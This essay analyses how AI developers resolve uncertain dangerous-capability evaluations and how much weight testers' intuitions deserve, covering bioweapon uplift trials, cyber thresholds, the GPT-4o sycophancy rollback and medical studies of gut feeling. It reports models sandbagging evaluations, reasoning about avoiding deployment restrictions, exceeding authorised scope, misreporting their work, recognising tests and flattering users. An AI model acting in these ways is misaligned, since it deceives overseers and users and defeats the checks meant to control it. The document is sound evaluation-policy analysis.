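The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory produced an unclear result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of summer 2025 with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the ordinary internet.

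Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be as low as 1.6% or as high as 17%. The result is therefore too imprecise to show that AI does not help.

Only nine people finished, too few to rule out that AI doubled the success rate. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and if AI doubled the success rate, each was about twice as likely to come from the AI group. The four-to-five split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the rate. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand would still put the chance of a doubling at about 29%.

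Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some other results suggest that AI did help. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

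How clear such a result is depends partly on how large an increase in success the company worries about. The trial is fairly reassuring about the models tested if the concern is only a fivefold increase, but it does little to resolve whether they cause a twofold one. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. But they were beginners at using AI, and better models had appeared by the time the results came out. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

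### Precautions against biological weapons

One of the models in that trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold in question concerned helping people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones.

Anthropic had run its own trial, in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written without AI scored an average of 25%, and those written with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Opus 4 passed this test because Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

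Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to rule out the danger, which was sensible because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true average without AI had been 20%, the ratio would have been about 3.2. The trial also had little chance of confirming the danger, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, short of the fivefold threshold.

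Other tests gave mixed results. On two sets of long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled the danger out and a score above 80% ruled it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other. On questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on only 17 of 33, below the threshold of 27. Outside specialists thought the model substantially raised the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, though it made critical errors.

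The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, between the two thresholds on both. Anthropic released it under the ordinary safeguards, relying on a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial and on specialists who found the model similar to its predecessor. However, the planning trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. So at Anthropic, an unclear score on one test called for more evidence but did not automatically lead to stricter safeguards.

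Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to strengthen the protections for its next top model, Opus 4, before it knew whether they were necessary. It wanted to be ready in time and to start learning from experience. The protections included classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to the ordinary safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

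In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm, which was the threshold. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave ChatGPT agent ten questions that required a difficult literature search. The system answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. On several other sets of questions it did no better than o3. Seven outside experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the system's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

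OpenAI's main reason for acting was that its previous models were already close to the threshold. Each new gain looked minor, but together the gains could put a model over it. Considering how close earlier models were to the threshold addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it. If five models in a row each improve by 8%, a test with a 10% margin of error may never detect a change, even though the fifth model is 47% better than the starting point.

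As a result, OpenAI had the system refuse prompts that might help someone make a biological weapon, and sent suspicious requests to experts for review. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

Precautions like these can last a long time. In February 2026 OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. The trial by Hong and colleagues would not have justified relaxing the safeguards, because its results left a doubling of success quite possible.

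### Hacking, from suspicion to proof

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a programming model released on February 5, describes the first time the company applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI identified three skills that past severe attacks had all required: finding exploitable weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It used one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor completed eight.

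OpenAI considered passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, because the simulated networks lacked the active defences and clutter of real ones. There was also some evidence that the model was below that level, since it solved none of the multi-stage attacks on which the security company Irregular tested it. OpenAI still applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

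Sam Altman described the model as the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). The system card states only that OpenAI was treating it as High. The two descriptions led to the same safeguards, but anyone later assessing how well OpenAI's tests find dangerous models shouldn't count this one as a confirmed case.

The safeguards left most customers with access. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use, and tracked suspicious accounts. Any logged-in user could use the model's hacking capabilities by default, but people who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity.

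A low score rules out danger only if the model performed as well as it could. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model sometimes underperformed deliberately on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Refusals can also lower a score and hide an ability, so OpenAI counts them as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Deliberate mistakes are harder to correct for because they look like ordinary ones.

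A model reaches the next cybersecurity threshold, Critical, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and the opinions of experts.

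OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including during training, for dangerous actions. OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

By September 1, OpenAI had much better evidence, which it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control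 of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so concluding that the model could attack "many" such systems still takes some judgement. But a working attack proves that the model can attack at least that target, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask.

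On the same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with access to its most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. The model refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to get round its safety training, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also added more layers of monitoring.

The stricter controls on internal work began 25 days before the definite finding. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff would have spent most of August working without some of those controls on a model that could break into well-defended systems.

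### Asking the staff

Anthropic resolved its doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 the other way, concluding that the model was below its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. The company had set scores below which it could easily rule the ability out, and according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" them. Anthropic admitted that its determination was more subjective than it would like. It relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long and complex tasks, and on a survey of employees.

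METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the survey covered 16 people. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to the card as quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. At least half of them therefore thought they were getting at least twice as much done.

This does not contradict Anthropic's finding, because a researcher can work twice as fast with a tool that would fail without her. Staff who use the model every day are also well placed to notice whether it could replace a junior colleague, and their evidence is more direct than anything available about biological weapons, where nobody can try the real thing. But their reported output ranged from 1.3 to eight times what it was before, so they may have been doing quite different jobs or measuring productivity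 in different ways.

A sample of 16 can also easily miss a minority view. If one in ten suitable employees thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. Employees also have an interest in the company's success and hear each other's opinions, so their answers are not fully independent. Anthropic could make such surveys more useful by deciding in advance how many people would have to express concern before it concluded that the ability could not be ruled out, and by also asking some outsiders with experience of the same work.

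Anthropic could rely less on the survey because it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports would cover the danger that a model might act against the company's interests and the safeguards against this. The report for Opus 4.6 was meant to meet the standard for models past the threshold, so that Anthropic would comply with its policy whether or not the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic concluded in the report that the overall risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible".

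This is a good but partial solution. A company that cannot tell whether a requirement applies can simply meet it. But the sabotage report deals mainly with harm from the model's own actions, while the research threshold also concerns how fast AI might improve. METR noted that Anthropic's separate claim, that the risk from automated research was very low, still rested mainly on the staff survey. Anthropic also published the sabotage report only after launching the model, so outsiders could not have examined it beforehand.

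The argument about sabotage also relies on behavioural tests, which have their own weaknesses. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common when it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested.

In another post on the model, thezvi said he would probably have been comfortable with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly, but he thought it had not taken enough time. He also reported that Peter Wildeford considered the reasons for clearing the model flimsy and objected to Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 itself to debug its testing software.

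Once a company has cleared one model, it can use that model as a reference for the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Such comparisons save a lot of work and are often reasonable, but any mistake in clearing the first model carries over to the second.

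### Whether cost influences the finding

A developer has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, because a declaration brings duties under its own policy. California could also fine it for breaking those published commitments. The incentive grows as the duties become more burdensome. One hypothesis is therefore that developers accept they "cannot rule out" a danger when the safeguards are manageable, and rely on judgement to clear a model when crossing the threshold would be burdensome.

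| Model | Ability in doubt | What crossing would require | How the company resolved the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Helping novices with weapons such as biological ones | Filters and security already prepared | Stricter safeguards |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same | The same | Cleared after comparing several tests |
| ChatGPT agent | Helping novices cause biological harm | Refusals, monitoring and expert review | Stricter safeguards |
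| GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking on a large scale | Monitoring and some identity checks | Stricter safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating entry-level AI research | A case about the model's own misbehaviour, which Anthropic wrote anyway | Cleared, mainly on staff judgement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacking well-defended systems unaided | Safeguards during development as well as at release | Stricter safeguards, then a definite finding |

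Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 fits the hypothesis best. Anthropic used its judgement to escalate Opus 4 even though it was on the safe side of the line in the planning trial, and to clear Opus 4.6 even though it had roughly reached the limits for easily ruling out danger. The safeguards for Opus 4 were ready and needed only moderate extra computing. The duties attached to thresholds for AI research could become much heavier at higher levels, where Anthropic thought one company alone might be unable to meet them.

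However, this is an inference from a pattern in six decisions by two companies. Neither company has said that the burden of safeguards affected a finding, and some of the cases don't fit the pattern well. Astra's safeguards were burdensome, since OpenAI delayed parts of its training and release, yet the company announced its doubts within a day of forming them. Anthropic could have applied its new safeguards to Sonnet 4 but cleared the model instead. For Opus 4.6, the sabotage report was supposed to meet the requirement whatever the finding, so crossing the threshold might have required little extra work. In November 2026, Anthropic did declare that its revised research threshold had been met, based on a forecast.

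The contrast between the two Opus models also has a possible innocent explanation. Anthropic can study the danger of biological weapons only through substitutes such as written plans, so a close result leaves a lot of doubt. But it can watch a model attempt AI research every day, and its staff may have seen that Opus 4.6 could not do a junior researcher's job, even though the tests had become too easy for it. Anthropic may also have had the safeguards for Opus 4 ready because it foresaw the danger, rather than because it chose to admit only dangers it was prepared to guard against.

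A company may also reasonably demand more evidence before accepting a higher cost. In the earlier Hand formula example, a $20 million precaution against a $5 billion loss was worthwhile if it removed a risk above 0.4%. A $500 million precaution would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk above 10%. If the risk is 5%, the company should adopt the cheaper precaution and may decline the more expensive one.

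But the cost of a safeguard does not affect what the model can do. In both cases the company should report the same 5% chance, and in the second it should add that it considers the safeguard too expensive. The worry is that a company will report having ruled out the danger to avoid paying for the safeguard. One way to make this less likely is to have the people who assess the model's abilities record their finding before anyone discusses which safeguards would follow, and to publish that finding even if the officers overrule it.

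How unclear results are treated also affects how thoroughly a company tests its models. Suppose a $1 million test would clear most harmless models, and stricter safeguards cost $20 million. If the company must adopt the safeguards when results are unclear, it has a good reason to pay for the test, which may save it $19 million. If it can release the model without them, the test can only cost it money, unless the company would bear enough of the harm to want the warning.

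## Testers' unease as evidence

In April 2025, OpenAI's tests of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, gave clearly good results, but some testers thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full account of the decision. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, mainly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each update, engineers trained the model on examples of ideal answers and then used reinforcement learning, with ratings that combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users.

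The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

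OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. The automated evaluations, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception served mainly to track progress. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experts talked to the model too, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks".

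Some of these experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no deployment test measured it. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the deployment process.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

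Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some user reports. ChatGPT praised a deliberately absurd business idea. It told someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them. The brief also cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so the reward signals may not have been the only cause.

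OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to add tests for sycophancy.

### What OpenAI could have known on launch day

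The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks. But hindsight makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. On launch day, OpenAI had a vague complaint from some testers and good results from several kinds of test. It expected the update to be subtle, and it could reverse a launch in about a day.

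But the user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. Training had rewarded the model for the kind of answer that gets a thumbs-up, and such trials measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. OpenAI should therefore have expected good results whether the update had made the model more helpful or only more flattering.

Suppose OpenAI had initially put the chance that the update had a serious behavioural fault at 5%, and that testers are four times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty model as about a sound one. Their unease raises the chance to about 17%. If a sound model is also three times as likely as a faulty one to do well with users, the good trial lowers the chance to about 7%. But if the suspected fault is one users enjoy, the good trial is not evidence against it, and the chance stays at about 17%.

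OpenAI could have worked this out before the launch. It knew it had added the new reward signal, and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to a 2023 Anthropic study which found that models of human preference often score well-written sycophantic answers above more accurate ones. It also lists public test sets for sycophancy, which would have taken few resources to run.

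Besides launching the update or withholding it, OpenAI could have waited a few days and asked the testers what felt off. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had internalised the Model Spec, so they could probably have said which of its principles the model seemed to be breaking. A dozen conversations in which a tester played a user with a terrible business plan might have exposed the problem.

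The testers' unease, together with a new reward for pleasing users and the lack of any test for flattery, gave OpenAI good reason to investigate further, just as the officer in the earlier example had good reason to open the logs. The unease alone would have been a weak reason to abandon the update. Given the evidence available that day, OpenAI's mistake seems to have been launching without investigating. If the testers had been unable to explain their unease and a sycophancy test had found no problem, launching would have been reasonable, even if the model had later turned out to have some other fault.

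This case does not show how often such warnings are right. Suppose a company has ten testers, each of whom feels uneasy about three models in ten, whether or not anything is wrong. If they form their opinions independently, 97% of models will make at least one of them uneasy. Almost every release, good or bad, will then have had a tester who warned about it. OpenAI did not disclose how many testers there were, how many were uneasy or whether they had felt the same about earlier updates. Georgetown Law listed related questions that were still open in July 2025, including who had approved the update and what score it had needed to pass.

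### A model held back for named faults

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Jain said the model was worse in both respects than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released at the start of the month. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

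Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. A model that asks for permission at every obstacle rarely oversteps, but it leaves much of the work to the user. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Its persistence may have caused both this improvement and its overstepping, much as agreeableness made the GPT-4o update both popular and harmful.

OpenAI had much firmer grounds in this case than it had with GPT-4o. Its staff could name the faults, had tests for them, and could compare the results with the previous model's. The decision therefore does not show whether OpenAI would keep its 2025 promise in a harder case, where the scores were good but testers could not say what was bothering them.

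OpenAI had stated part of its standard for release beforehand. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to treat deception as one of the faults that could block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. At the launch, OpenAI also reported results from a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its scope. It had designed the test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

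The public knew roughly what OpenAI would measure, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a pass mark. The release conditions in its Preparedness Framework depend on dangerous capabilities, which do not include honesty about completed work. The bar might have been a fixed score, a rule that no model may be worse than the one before, or the overall judgement of the people in charge. These could lead to different decisions. For example, if the previous model exceeded its scope in 0% of cases, a rule against getting worse would fail a model that did so in 1% of cases, while a 5% limit would pass it.

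An unstated standard is less suspicious when a company uses it to hold a model back, because holding the model back costs the company money. But leaving the standard unstated lets the company apply a different one to the next model.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the faults and to use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It hoped to build later models from the same base model. The day after the announcement, it published proposals for safety cases, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The proposals therefore did not provide the missing standard that a model must meet to be released.

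OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The next day OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

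These are changes to the process, and the evidence about the model itself is more mixed. According to the system card's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception".

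Suppose a user asks a model to report on five databases, and it cannot open one of them. If it reports on the other four without mentioning this, the user may make a decision based on incomplete figures. This fault is at least closely related to one of the two for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much better they are than the scrapped model. The scrapped model may have been much less honest than GPT-6 Astra, and the new one only slightly less. If so, OpenAI could have applied the same standard to both decisions. If it had published a pass mark in September, outsiders could have checked whether it did.

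Similar scores may also hide a decline. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. If that is right, companies will have a greater need for people who can notice problems that the scores miss, though such people may not exist.

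### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting the errors of intuitive judgement. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions quickly without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle when an expert's intuition is reliable and found, somewhat to their surprise, that they mostly agreed.

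In their account, skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation resembles what the expert has met before, and the expert recalls an answer, often without knowing what the cue was. People can acquire this skill only if the environment contains cues that are reliably related to what happens next and they have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking shares for the long term does not, since the available cues are poor predictors of future prices.

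One of their examples is a study of nurses who cared for premature babies. Experienced nurses could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had been responding to real features of the babies, and a careful interviewer could identify those features so that a colleague could check them. OpenAI could have tried similar interviews with its testers in an afternoon.

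Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people without real skill can feel just as sure as people who have it. Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. They describe a physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he felt patients' tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients.

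A tester who distrusts a model may spend twice as long trying to break it and find twice as many faults. Her suspicion then looks justified, although she might have found as many in any other model with the same effort. To guard against this, a company can have someone else spend equal time on the suspected model and the previous one, ideally without knowing which is which.

### Formulas, experts and broken legs

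Many studies have compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction, in which a formula or fixed rule combines the information. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues pooled 136 of them from medicine, psychology and related fields. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage even when the experts were more experienced.

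These studies are weaker support than they seem for OpenAI's decision to trust its tests over its testers, because their formulas generally came from past cases in which researchers knew the outcome. For example, researchers might take the records of thousands of patients, find which measurements had predicted death, and check the resulting formula on new patients. AI companies' test scores have rarely been validated in a similar way. Nobody has taken several hundred model releases, recorded which ones caused harm, and worked out what combination of scores would have predicted it. Officers who decide that a model is ready because of good scores and a favourable trial are therefore making an expert judgement themselves, even though they use numbers to make it.

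Even a good formula can miss something. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began this line of research in the 1950s, imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that the professor has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would override the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in the original data had one.

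A fact like this is useful because other people can check it, its effect on the outcome is obvious, and the formula clearly did not take it into account. Experts who are free to override a formula tend to see such exceptions where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who adjust a formula's predictions introduce more errors than they correct.

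The testers' unease about GPT-4o was a reason to investigate, but not enough by itself to discount the user trial. The new reward signal was a much stronger reason to discount it, because staff could describe the signal exactly, it could produce flattery in a known way, and the trial could not detect that flattery. The testers' unease should have prompted OpenAI to look for such a reason.

Companies can also have testers rate separate features of a model and use a formula to combine the ratings. In a study published in 1972, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn had pathologists examine tissue samples from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rate several features of each sample, and then rate the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did, which suggests that they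 noticed useful information but weighed it badly.

An AI company could likewise ask testers whether each model feels right and have them rate it from one to ten on traits such as flattery, evasiveness and persistence after a refusal. It would need many releases to find good weights for these ratings. Until then, it could compare them with the previous model's ratings. A jump in flattery from three to seven would have been hard to dismiss as subjective.

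### Gut feelings about sick children

Research on family doctors is a closer parallel to the GPT-4o decision because it separates a doctor's ordinary assessment from a feeling that something is wrong. Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' Gut Feeling About Serious Infections in Children*, studied 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Belgium. The doctors recorded whether the illness looked serious and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why.

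In 3,369 of the children, the illness did not look serious. Six of these children later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about two of the six, and also about 44 children who turned out not to have a serious infection:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor felt uneasy | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor did not feel uneasy | 4 | 3,319 |

Overall, about one in 560 of these children had a serious infection. The figure was one in 23 when the doctor felt uneasy and about one in 830 when the doctor did not. Unease was therefore about 25 times as common for the seriously ill children as for the others. This ratio is uncertain because there were only six serious cases (95% confidence interval about 8 to 82), but even a ratio of 8 would make the doctor's unease valuable.

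The feeling was still a false alarm 44 times out of 46, and it missed most of the serious cases. Serious infections were so rare that even a good warning sign would be wrong most of the time. Sending every child who prompted the feeling straight to hospital would frighten many families for nothing, but examining the child again or asking the parents to come back the next day would be little trouble.

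The feeling was often a response to things the doctor could have described, such as drowsiness, abnormal breathing or a child who did not laugh. It was also far more common when the parents, who were not medical experts but had seen the child ill before, thought this illness was different.

If AI testers were as good as these doctors at sensing problems, their unease would be right more often than the doctors', because faulty models are probably more common than seriously ill children in a family doctor's surgery. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault that the standard tests miss. If testers felt uneasy 25 times as often about faulty updates as about sound ones, their unease would raise the chance of a fault from 5% to about 57%. A ratio of 8 would raise it to about 30% and a ratio of 2 to about 10%, but nobody has published the actual ratio for AI testers.

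### How AI testers compare

AI testers meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions better for some faults than for others. They probably judge a model's manner best. A tester who talks to a flattering model sees the flattery directly. Feedback also comes quickly, because millions of people use the model and complain; in the GPT-4o case, it took about two days.

Testers' judgement is much less reliable for rare or hidden faults. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a tester who holds 500 conversations has about a one in 2,000 chance of seeing it, so her feeling that the model is fine is very weak evidence. Testers also get almost no feedback on catastrophic risks, because no model has yet caused a catastrophe whose warning signs they could learn.

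Dangerous skills are also hard to judge from conversation, particularly if the model conceals them. OpenAI's own biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but one outside group found large improvements, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. thezvi suspects that the model detected it was being tested and held back. This is a reasonable guess from the pattern of results, but somebody would have to check it by testing the model in ways it did not recognise.

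Each new model also differs from the last, sometimes because the company has changed the training method. A sign of a fault in one model may be harmless in the next, and a new kind of fault may produce none of the familiar signs. A doctor's knowledge of children stays useful for longer, because children's bodies work much the same way from year to year.

However, a tester may know one family of models very well. Someone who had used GPT-4o every working day for a year, through five major updates, might be good at noticing when the model was not behaving as usual, even if she could not diagnose the problem. Her unease would mainly be evidence that the model had changed. It would not show whether the change was for the worse, since a real improvement in a model's manner can also feel wrong to someone used to the old one. Her experience would also be less useful when a company replaces the base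 model than when it updates an existing one.

This suggests that the weight a company gives a tester's unease should depend on the kind of fault she is uneasy about. An experienced designer's complaint about tone deserves a good deal of weight, but her confidence that a model could not help with a cyberattack deserves much less, unless she also has experience of cyberattacks. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" to describe how professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others, and often cannot tell where the boundary lies.

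According to Exame (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November 2026 that some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never reach the public. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people. The employees have direct experience of the models, so their concern is worth taking seriously. But outsiders do not know how many of their colleagues are unworried, or how often the same employees worried about earlier models that turned out well.

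### Records that would measure accuracy

A company could find out at little expense how good its testers' judgement is by recording their estimates. Before seeing the test scores or talking to colleagues, each tester would write down how likely she thinks the model is to have each of several kinds of serious fault. She would do this for every model, including those she likes, because a list of warnings alone cannot show how often she is uneasy for no reason. If her estimates are sound, about one in five of the models she gives a 20% chance of having a particular kind of fault should turn out to have it.

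The company would also have to define a serious fault beforehand. It might count any behaviour that leads it to withdraw a model or that would have blocked the launch if anyone had known about it. Someone who has not seen the testers' estimates should then decide whether each model had such a fault. Otherwise, people will read a vague remark that a model felt off as a prediction of whatever went wrong.

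Suppose that after 60 releases the record looks like this:

| | Faulty models | Sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Testers uneasy | 4 | 9 |
| Testers comfortable | 2 | 45 |

The testers were uneasy about two-thirds of the faulty models and one-sixth of the sound ones, so their unease was four times as common when something was wrong. The chance of a fault rose from 10% to 31% when they were uneasy and fell to about 4% when they were comfortable. An officer who knew these figures could weigh a tester's complaint against a good trial without deciding whether to trust intuition in general.

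A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. If testers are uneasy about a model and engineers fix the fault before launch, the released model works well and the warning looks like a false alarm. If the company withholds the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody finds out what it would have done after release. The record should therefore concern the version the testers used, which the company should keep and examine thoroughly afterwards. The company should examine a random sample of the models that nobody worried about just as thoroughly, since a model with an undetected fault will otherwise count as a success.

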